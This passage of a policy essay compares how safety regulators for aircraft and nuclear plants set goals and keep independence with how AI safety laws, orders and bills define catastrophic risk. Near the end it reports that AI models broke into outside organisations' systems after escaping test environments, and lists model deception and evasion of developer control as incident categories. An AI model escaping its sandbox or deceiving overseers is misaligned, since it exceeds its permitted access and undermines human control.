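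After the Lion Air crash, an FAA analysis estimated that MCAS could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The FAA reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The Ethiopian crash happened three months after the analysis.

The inquiries disagreed about delegation. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that FAA staff knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's proposals independently. The House committee blamed Boeing's assumptions and secrecy, along with "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. But an expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary reported in January 2020 that delegation was effective and should continue, with improvements.

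The expert committee was right that the FAA could not manage without delegation, but its argument is less convincing as a defence of how the FAA delegated in this case. More staff might not have uncovered information that Boeing was hiding, but the assumption about pilots was in the safety analysis, and a few FAA specialists with a simulator could have tested it in days. The FAA needed to do that testing itself because the rating of the whole system depended on the assumption.

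### What Congress changed

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It kept delegation but restricted it in several ways:

- The FAA must check the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical new design feature before it delegates approval of that feature.
- The FAA must approve each new employee whom a large manufacturer chooses to act on its behalf.
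- A manufacturer's managers may not interfere with those employees, and can face fines if they do.
- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that move the flight controls automatically.

Putting the law into practice took years. The FAA (2022) was still planning its disclosure policy almost two years later. It did not publish the revised delegation procedures, with clearer steps for dealing with interference, until fiscal 2025.

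Congress also relaxed one provision of the 2020 law, which gave manufacturers two years before new airliners would need a modern system for alerting the crew to faults. Two further versions of the 737 MAX were not ready in time, and in December 2022 Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing add other safety features to the whole MAX fleet.

In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted four bolts. The fault was in manufacturing, which the 2020 reforms had hardly touched. A month later, an expert group created by the 2020 law reported that Boeing's senior managers and its other employees had very different views of the company's safety culture. In May 2024 Congress passed a law telling the FAA to improve the model it uses to supervise factories when production is increasing. The FAA has finished that update and added engineers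 to oversee companies with delegated powers.

The FAA is returning more authority to Boeing to certify its own aircraft while the company tries to build the 737 MAX faster. In November 2026, the inspector general opened an audit of how the FAA oversees aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026).

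## Keeping goals and budgets from being overridden

A regulator with a clear goal and enough inspectors can still fail if somebody with power over it wants a plant to open even if it doesn't meet that goal. That person may be a minister, or the head of the agency if the law also tells the agency to help the industry grow. The usual first defence is to have one organisation regulate safety and another promote the industry.

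### Separating promotion from regulation

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both developing and regulating civilian nuclear power. At hearings in 1972 and 1973, several of the AEC's own experts revealed doubts about reactors' emergency cooling systems, and critics accused the agency of playing down those doubts to protect the industry. Congress abolished the AEC in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation, and a separate agency, later part of the Department of Energy, took over research and development. No accident inquiry prompted the change. Safety was one motive, but after the 1973 oil embargo, President Nixon also wanted one agency to develop every kind of energy.

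Most of the AEC's regulatory staff moved to the NRC. After Three Mile Island, a presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny found that the old promotional attitude still influenced them. Kemeny's commission wanted to replace the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator whom the president could dismiss. The White House and Congress rejected that model (House Oversight Committee, 2012).

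The FAA had a similar double role from 1958. In May 1996 a fire in the cargo hold of a ValuJet airliner caused a crash that killed 110 people. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed a contractor that had packed oxygen generators badly, the airline for not supervising it, and the FAA for not requiring smoke detectors and fire suppression in such holds. The board had asked for that equipment in 1988, but the FAA decided it was not worth the cost. The calculation may have been honest, but the FAA's duty to encourage aviation made it look suspect.

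Congress removed the promotional duty that October and made safety the FAA's highest priority. The legislators who settled the final text said they wanted to correct a public perception and did not expect the FAA to reorganise. Despite the new wording, FAA managers overruled their own experts at Boeing's request two decades later.

The Minerals Management Service, part of the US Department of the Interior, had a more direct conflict of interest. It leased offshore areas to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them and inspected their rigs. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and started a huge oil spill. A presidential commission blamed poor risk management by BP and its contractors. It also found that the agency's interest in revenue had outweighed safety, and that its staff lacked the training and money to oversee deepwater drilling.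 In the Gulf of Mexico, the agency had 55 inspectors for about 3,000 facilities.

Within weeks of the explosion, the interior secretary ordered the agency split into separate bodies for leasing, revenue and safety. This removed the conflict of interest but did not by itself produce better procedures. In 2016 GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the new safety bureau was still using investigation and enforcement procedures from before the disaster.

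Before the Fukushima accident, Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. The Japanese parliament's inquiry called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and TEPCO, the plant's owner. It found that the regulator and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami could cut off all power at the plant.

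Japan replaced the regulator with the Nuclear Regulation Authority in September 2012. Its five commissioners serve five-year terms and need parliament's approval, and the law restricts staff moves to offices that promote nuclear power. In November 2024 the authority refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because an active fault might run beneath it, the first such refusal under the new system. The refusal is better evidence of changed behaviour than the American cases, although the authority also had stricter rules to apply.

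All four regulators had other weaknesses, such as poor rules or too few experts, so it is hard to tell how much harm the double role did by itself. Separating the two roles is still worthwhile because it costs little and removes an obvious reason for an official to ignore a problem.

### Fixed terms, dismissal and money

Moving promotion to another agency doesn't protect a regulator from a president who wants it to be lenient. For that, Congress gave the NRC several legal protections, which a participant described at a private meeting of former commissioners and senior staff that Bowen and Ponangi (2026), in *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator*, summarised:

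- Commissioners need the Senate's approval and serve five-year terms that end in different years.
- The president may dismiss one only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.
- No more than three of the five may belong to the same party.
- The commission can act only if at least three members take part and a majority agrees.

Because one commissioner's term ends each year, a president who inherited five hostile commissioners would normally need about three years to replace a majority. If the president could dismiss them at will, it would take only as long as the Senate needed to confirm their successors.

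These protections never made the NRC fully independent. Stein points out in *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* that presidents have always chosen its commissioners and approved its budget requests, and have sometimes picked people to tighten or loosen the rules. Independence can also protect commissioners who work slowly. Since 2019, commissioners had taken an average of 270 days to vote on staff proposals, although the NRC's procedures allow 18 to 60 days. No president dismissed any of them for neglect of duty.

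British law, by contrast, lets ministers give HSE general directions but does not let them tell it how to enforce safety law in a particular case. An elected politician can therefore change the policy but cannot excuse one company from it.

Some agencies also have their own source of money, but this protects them only while their leaders want to use it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US financial regulator, gets its money from the Federal Reserve instead of a yearly appropriation. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024. In February 2025 the bureau's new acting director, also the White House budget director, asked the Federal Reserve for no money for the next quarter. Congress then cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half.

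### The 2025 executive orders

President Trump's order of 18 February 2025, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (2025), puts independent agencies under much closer supervision. They must send significant draft rules to the White House before publishing them. The White House budget office reviews their spending and may stop them from spending on particular activities if the law allows. Their staff must follow the president's and the attorney general's interpretations of the law. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's decisions on monetary policy.

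The budget office's control over spending matters even for the NRC, which gets most of its money from fees, because the office could in principle block a type of inspection that companies had already paid for.

Trump's second order, on 23 May 2025, was about the NRC alone. In the Federal Register's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), he argued that the agency had tried to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" without proper regard for the cost. Companies had completed 133 of the reactors that the government authorised between 1954 and 1978, but only two of those authorised since had entered commercial operation. The order gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor. It also required the agency to finish rewriting its regulations within 18 months and to cut staff.

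In the order, Trump accused the NRC of prolonging reviews to maximise its hourly fees. This complaint is weak, because any extra hours the NRC bills only reduce what it collects through the annual levy.

The order also made "facilitating nuclear power" part of the NRC's mission, which partly restores the double role that Congress ended in 1974. Trump cited a 2024 law in which Congress told the agency not to limit nuclear energy unnecessarily. The law's instruction is narrower, because a regulator can drop an unnecessary rule without being responsible for the industry's growth.

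Two senior Democrats wrote in a letter to the NRC's chairman, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), that the rewrite covered 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents by September 2026. They asked what results would lead the NRC to restore a requirement it had dropped. It was a good question, because without a threshold for restoring requirements, the agency could treat any later decline in safety as acceptable.

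### The dismissal of a commissioner

On 13 June 2025, the White House fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic NRC commissioner whose term ran until 2029, by email. No president had fired an NRC commissioner before, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. The White House did not accuse Hanson of any of the three offences in the law. A spokeswoman said that organisations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Trump fires Democratic commissioner of independent agency that oversees nuclear safety* (2025).

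Hanson had spoken out against cuts to the federal workforce, according to *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026). Annie Caputo, a Republican commissioner who had long wanted faster licensing, resigned that summer. She gave family reasons, but people who knew her told Camacho that she was unhappy about the Energy Department's influence over the agency or about not becoming chair. By August 2026, the commission was back to five members, with a Republican majority, according to *The transformation of the NRC* (Geiger, 2026).

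The Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* has since made it much harder for a commissioner to challenge such a dismissal. On 29 June 2026, the justices held by six votes to three that Congress cannot limit the president's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. They overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed such limits. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who answers to the voters, so anyone who uses that power must answer to the president.

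The ruling directly covers only the FTC, but similar protections at dozens of agencies now seem to be on "precarious legal footing", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The NRC's protection is probably one of them. The law lists the same three grounds for dismissal for both agencies, and both make binding rules and enforce them against companies.

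On the same day, the Court upheld the protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the Fed's distinct history. Justice Sotomayor, who dissented in the FTC case, asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt. There is no good practical answer, because a president may want lower interest rates before an election even if they cause inflation later, and may also want a reactor approved quickly even if its faults would appear only under a successor.

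Congress could still require four of the NRC's five commissioners to agree on important decisions, so that one party could not act alone. The disadvantage is that decisions could take longer. When the NRC had only three commissioners, from 2016 to 2018, each could block a decision by not voting, and Stein notes that votes took longer.

### Democratic control and faster licensing

The administration is right that somebody accountable to voters should decide how much risk the public must accept. Making that decision means weighing one group's safety against another group's electricity bills, and engineers have no special authority to do that. Kemeny's commission, which did not favour the industry, also wanted the president to be able to dismiss the head of the NRC. Roberts added that agencies outside the president's control often become more obedient to Congress.

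This is a good argument for letting elected leaders set the safety goal in public, as the British taskforce on nuclear regulation proposed. It does much less to justify private negotiations over the rules that put the goal into practice, because voters can hardly hold a president responsible for weakening a rule if they never see the original draft. Camacho reports that NRC draft rules now become public only once the agency and the White House agree on them, and that the president decides if they cannot. One participant at the meeting that Bowen and Ponangi describe expected the commissioners' written votes, which used to explain their reasons, to stay secret for 20 years or more.

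The administration has sped up reactor permitting. In November 2026 the NRC gave a four-reactor project in Texas its construction permit within 18 months, according to August (2026), in *Reactor Permits Pile Up Under Trump as Democrats Prepare to Take Over*. It was the third advanced reactor project the agency had cleared for construction that year. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, denies that faster work has compromised safety. Acharya (2026), in *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*, quotes him as saying that the agency should not isolate itself from the country's needs.

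But the Texas permit also supports the critics' case, because Dow, the chemical company whose site would host the reactors, has not decided to build them. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists blames the shortage of new American reactors more on cheap natural gas and a lack of finance than on regulation. White House review has also caused delays. The commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion energy in May 2025, but it was still at the White House the following February.

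Critics worry more about what happens when the NRC wants to refuse something. Three of its officials told Camacho that it made major decisions only with the consent of the White House or the Energy Department. Commissioner David Wright told senators that an Energy Department lawyer had expected the NRC to "sort of rubber-stamp" designs that other departments had approved. Another person familiar with the meeting disputed this and said the lawyer had proposed simultaneous reviews. Guidance from January 2026 lets NRC staff question developers during the other departments' reviews. Stephen Burns, a former NRC chair, welcomed the guidance but is waiting to see whether the NRC still exercises its own judgement.

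Burns, Macfarlane and Meserve (2025), in *Why the US must protect the independence of its nuclear regulator*, warned that the White House could undermine safety requirements that other countries treat as a model. Supporters of nuclear power also have reason to worry. The American Nuclear Society (2025), a professional body, objected that arbitrarily dismissing commissioners creates uncertainty and could delay new reactors. A future president who opposed nuclear power could use the same authority to dismiss every commissioner who had approved a reactor.

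No reactor licensed under the new system has run long enough to show whether it is less safe. One participant in Bowen and Ponangi's meeting saw no immediate danger but feared problems years later, when the people responsible would have left the government.

### Outside checks

If a president can dismiss a regulator's leaders, people who don't work for the regulator become more important. Four kinds of outsider commonly check its work:

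| Check | What it examines | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| ICAO audit | Whether a government can oversee its aviation industry | Scores and serious concerns |
| IAEA peer review | How a nuclear regulator compares with international standards | Usually, but the host country can decline |
| Statutory advisory committee | Reactor designs and proposed rules, in the NRC's case | Reports and most meetings |
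| National auditor | How well an agency does its job and whether it has acted on earlier advice | Most reports |

ICAO's auditors ask each government several hundred questions, for example about its laws and how it trains inspectors. The score is the percentage of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer. Every question counts equally, so a country with too few inspectors might lose only a few points, although the shortage would affect all the inspectors' work.

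The audits have the most effect when other countries act on them. In 2015 ICAO announced a "significant safety concern" about the way Thailand certified its airlines, and Japan and South Korea restricted new flights by Thai carriers. Thailand set up a new aviation authority within the year and began to recertify its international airlines, and ICAO withdrew the warning in 2017. The threat to tourism and the airlines' income probably influenced Thailand more than the audit score itself.

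Nuclear peer reviews have less force. A team of foreign regulators visits at the host government's invitation, although European Union law requires members to arrange a review at least every ten years. In 2007, one team concluded that Japan's regulator was "effectively independent" of the office that promoted nuclear power, and suggested only that the law could make this clearer. The Fukushima accident four years later showed that the team had badly misjudged the regulator. The reviewers had compared Japan's arrangements with the international standard, and learned little from this about whether officials would stand up to TEPCO.

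A later review was more useful. In 2016 the review team told the new Nuclear Regulation Authority that its inspections were too rigid. The authority wanted to improve, and the review helped it make the case for new legislation. Parliament changed the law in 2017, and since 2020 inspectors have had much freer access to plants.

In 1956 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards doubted that a proposed experimental reactor near Detroit would be safe. The AEC approved construction anyway and withheld the committee's report. Congress responded in 1957 by making the committee permanent by law and requiring it to publish its reports on licence applications. Part of the reactor's core melted in 1966, although little radioactive material escaped. The committee now advises the NRC, which can reject its advice but has to do so publicly.

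In a 2025 order, Trump told the NRC to reduce the committee to the minimum the law requires and limit its licensing reviews to "truly novel or noteworthy" issues. In its 2026 review, published by the NRC, the committee already concentrated on the novel aspects of five topics in the proposed reactor rules. In November the NRC announced a rule to make the narrower role permanent. The rule can take effect in late January 2027 at the earliest, and serious objections could delay it. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, in support.

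A small committee can reasonably concentrate on new designs, but familiar designs can fail too. The accident at Three Mile Island happened at a conventional plant and began with an ordinary equipment failure. Much will depend on whether the committee can choose for itself which issues are noteworthy.

National auditors have the best record of follow-up. GAO tracks its recommendations and typically finds that agencies have carried out about three-quarters of them within four years. In that figure, a minor change to a form counts the same as a major reform, and agencies probably find the minor changes easier. GAO's advice on high-containment laboratories, for example, had produced no result after four years.

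GAO works for Congress, and a president cannot dismiss its head. Inspectors general, who audit individual departments, have less protection. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the one who audited the FAA. A federal judge later ruled that Trump had broken the law by not giving Congress 30 days' notice, but did not reinstate them. The transportation department's audit office continued under an acting head, and a year later it published its critical report on the FAA's oversight of United Airlines.

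## The safety goals governments have written for AI

None of the main laws on AI safety sets a limit on how likely a catastrophe is allowed to be. The laws apply mainly to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They mostly define what would count as a catastrophe, require the developer to publish a plan for preventing one, and let the developer decide how much risk is acceptable. The plan resembles the safety case that a British nuclear operator writes, except that the operator has to meet risk levels chosen by someone else.

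### The Seoul commitments

AI companies began setting their own risk thresholds before any law required them to. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to define thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "intolerable" without adequate safeguards. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

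Britain's Health and Safety Executive also calls some risks intolerable, but it sets a numerical limit that applies to every company. At the Seoul summit, each company chose its own thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate". More than two dozen governments said there that they would work on shared thresholds before the next summit, in Paris. The Paris declaration of February 2025 contained no shared thresholds, and the United States and Britain did not sign it.

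AI companies did somewhat better than governments at writing safety goals. By 2025 METR, a group that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published safety frameworks. But nothing obliged the companies to keep their promises. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its 2023 pledge not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards ready, *Time* magazine reported.

The frameworks have had most of their influence through legislation. California's frontier AI law, passed in 2025, made them compulsory for the largest companies. The legislature observed that the major developers had already made such frameworks "an industry best practice".

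### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024. It requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test them, "assess and mitigate" the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A systemic risk is, roughly, a danger from the most capable models that could spread widely and seriously harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. This figure only determines which models the rules cover, and a model just below it may be more dangerous than one just above.

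The EU's AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and the severity of harm, as engineers do, but gives no acceptable value for either. Its separate rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, require that the remaining risk be "judged to be acceptable", but the Act does not specify what would make it acceptable.

A code of practice from July 2025 gives more detail. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. As with a British Approved Code of Practice, a company may ignore the code if it can show another way that it complies with the law.

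Under the safety chapter, a developer must consider at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For each danger, the developer normally defines risk tiers based on what a model can do and explains how it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond the model's current abilities. The developer must also leave a safety margin. It may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

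Suppose two developers measure how often novices, with a model's help, complete a difficult laboratory step that is also needed to make a dangerous virus. The first sets its unacceptable tier at 30 percent and the second at 60 percent. Novices succeed 45 percent of the time with each developer's model. The first developer must add safeguards or hold its model back, while the second can release its model unchanged. Both have followed the code if they can justify their figures.

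The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can at least check the justification, because it receives each signatory's framework and a report on each model. The Commission can demand documents and test a model itself. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order it to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. The developer therefore makes the first decision, and the Commission can overrule it. But an official who thought 60 percent was too high would have no published level to cite, like the inspector who ordered a second fuel tank at the chemical store.

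### California's definition of a catastrophe

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It followed SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Unlike SB 53, SB 1047 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Goodwin (2025) compares the two bills.

The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model must have caused the harm in one of three ways:

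- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human supervision
- by evading the control of its developer or user

An earlier draft set the figure at 100 people, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Lowering it to 50 made the law cover more possible disasters but did not make any of them less acceptable.

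SB 53 specifies the size of an accident but not its frequency, and an F-N curve needs both. HSE's limit for major industrial sites uses almost the same size and adds a frequency of once in 5,000 years. Under SB 53, one Californian developer could accept a 1 in 100 chance of such an accident each year while its competitor accepts 1 in a million, and both could comply.

SB 53 instead requires a developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, and uses outside evaluators. With each new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessment. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, a summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

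The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. This makes the company's promises enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to keep them vague. A prosecutor can easily find out whether a company kept a promise to have an outside laboratory test every model before release, but almost anything the company does will satisfy a promise to "consider" outside testing. The maximum penalty per violation is also only 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company subject to these duties.

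Nobody in the state government has a duty to test the models. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports, but the law gives it no power to inspect a laboratory or block a release. The public sees less than the office does, because companies may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, and the incident reports are exempt from public records requests. From January 2027, the office must publish an anonymized summary of the reports each year.

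### The limit that New York repealed

New York came closest to adopting a binding limit. The legislature's version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act included a one-sentence prohibition: a large developer "shall not deploy a frontier model" if this would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The attorney general could have asked a court to stop a company, and fines could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

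Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 only after the legislature had agreed to change it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), she had reportedly threatened to veto it or replace the whole text with California's law. The amendments she signed in March 2026 removed the ban and adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk.

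The governor's concern about specificity was reasonable. "Unreasonable risk" is as vague as "adequate protection" in American nuclear law, and a developer could not have known how a court would read it. New York could have defined the phrase, as the FAA did for "extremely improbable", but the legislature deleted the limit instead. The specific requirements in the final law are mainly about paperwork.

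The new text (New York State Senate, 2026) is still somewhat stronger than California's. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Large developers must register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can write further rules. Registration opened on 10 November 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Attorney General Letitia James has announced a unit to enforce it (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). A similar law in Illinois, SB 315, also starts in 2027 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026).

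The rewriting of New York's bill also narrowed what companies have to report. Under the final law, as in California, an incident normally counts only if somebody dies or is injured, a catastrophe happens, or a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The original bill also covered failures of technical controls and models acting without a user's request, if these showed an increased risk of critical harm. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models broke into other organisations' systems after reaching the internet from a test environment. Nobody was hurt and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, so the final law's definition probably excludes these cases. The original bill would have been much more likely to cover such near misses.

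### The federal orders and the White House accord

The United States has no general federal law on private AI systems. 張 (2026), in *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*, found no such law among the public laws of the current Congress as of 4 November 2026. President Trump has relied on executive orders and voluntary agreements.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order of 2 June, has the government set a threshold for AI models' cyberattack capabilities. It requires federal agencies to develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

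Developers can legally decline to take part, and the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. The threshold identifies models that deserve attention, but the order does not specify what result would make a model too dangerous to release. Outsiders cannot examine the threshold because the test is secret. It is reasonable to keep the test questions secret, since they might help an attacker, but there is less reason to hide how the government would judge the results. The order covers only cyberattacks and sets no threshold for biological weapons or loss of control.

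Trump's order of 29 September 2026 requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official documents, as Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*.

On the same day, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company monitors its models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended). An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent outsider checks again, and a committee of independent directors oversees the results.

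This is a sensible procedure, and independent audits go further than California's law, which only requires a company to describe how it uses outsiders. But an auditor needs a standard, and under the accord the auditor assesses whether the company's own controls are working. An auditor could therefore truthfully report that the controls work as designed even if they allow too much risk.

The accord adds no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

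*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. It also describes the administration's current approach as, in effect, approval before release. If this description is right, federal officials are already deciding which models are safe enough to release, without a published standard or a law that requires one.

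### Bills in Congress

Early federal proposals offered companies relief from state laws. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would override state AI laws for three years. One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The draft would also establish in law the government's AI testing centre, then called CAISI, and add rules on frontier models. A House committee has approved a separate bill on the centre, with funding of $20 million a year for now (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*).

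Trump had already tried in December 2025 to restrain the states with an executive order, which the government lists in *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so a general override of state laws would need an act of Congress.

By September the mood had changed, after several companies admitted that their models had broken into outside systems. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Other Senate negotiators drafted a bill with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, though it would still have overridden state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A duty of care is a kind of outcome goal. Judges would gradually decide what it required, as with "reasonably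 practicable" in Britain, probably after somebody had been harmed.

Hashim and colleagues counted three serious frontier AI bills by 4 December. The oldest is Trahan's FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. In July, *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) described it as a possible first comprehensive federal framework. Trahan has since revised the bill. The others are the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three House members, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to test advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, a marked change from the draft Trahan co-wrote six months earlier.

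The MONITOR Act goes furthest, because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. An official who can refuse a licence has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the first developer refused will ask what the standard is. Congress left that problem to the nuclear regulator in 1954, and the agency took 32 years to publish its safety goals.

Anthropic has been circulating its own AI safety bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, and it would not require evaluators to have a licence. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic replied that the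 wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

The word "imminent" would make the test very hard to meet. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that killed 50 people would be at five times HSE's limit for an industrial site, yet a government lawyer would struggle to call the disaster imminent. The bill would also leave the burden of proof with the government, whereas an applicant for a reactor licence has to show that the reactor is safe.

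None of these bills has become law. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) describes AI bills waiting in committee as members prepare for the new Congress, which convenes in January 2027. Sponsors of any bill that has not passed by then will have to reintroduce it.

### Britain, the Paris Call and China

Britain has proposed an international agreement on AI before proposing a law of its own. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants it to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office. "Humans must remain in control" is a goal like the NRC's "no significant additional risk",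 but so far it lacks a measurable objective.

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The commitments are vague. Signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web notes in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that the Call sets no deadlines or common risk limits.

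China announced on 3 November 2026 that it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, the news site ifeng reported. It has not said what level of risk the standards will allow. An existing Chinese standard shows that a government can set a numerical pass mark for AI. In 2024 the country's cybersecurity standards committee published requirements for chatbots and similar services, which became the basis for a 2025 national standard. Among other tests, a company samples at least 1,000 of its model's answers, and at least 90 percent must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse.

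An inspector can repeat these tests in a day. But the standard mainly covers forbidden content, including political content, and a sample of 1,000 answers reveals little about rare disasters. Even if all 1,000 were acceptable, we could conclude by the rule of three only that fewer than about 1 in 330 answers are unacceptable.

### Who chooses the level

The table sorts these texts by the kind of goal they contain. Besides outcome goals and procedures, it includes thresholds, which are measured levels that trigger action, and disclosure, which means giving information to the public or the government.

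| Text | Type of goal | Who chooses the acceptable level | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Threshold, disclosure | Each company | No |
| EU AI Act | Outcome without a number, procedure | Developer first, then the Commission | Yes |
| EU code of practice | Threshold, procedure | Developer | Voluntary, but a route to compliance |
| California SB 53 | Disclosure, procedure | Developer | Yes |
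| New York RAISE Act, original | Outcome ("unreasonable risk") | Courts | Repealed before it took effect |
| New York RAISE Act, final | Disclosure, procedure | Developer | From 1 January 2027 |
| June 2026 executive order | Threshold for cyber abilities | Nobody (the NSA only decides which models count) | No |
| White House accord | Procedure | Each company | No |
| FRONTIER, SAFE AI and MONITOR bills | Procedure, with power to block | A new federal regulator | Not law |
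| Anthropic's draft bill | Outcome ("imminent catastrophic risk") | Courts | Not law |
| Manchester Compact | Outcome in words, procedure, disclosure | Nobody yet | Proposal |
| Paris Call | Procedure, disclosure | Nobody | No |
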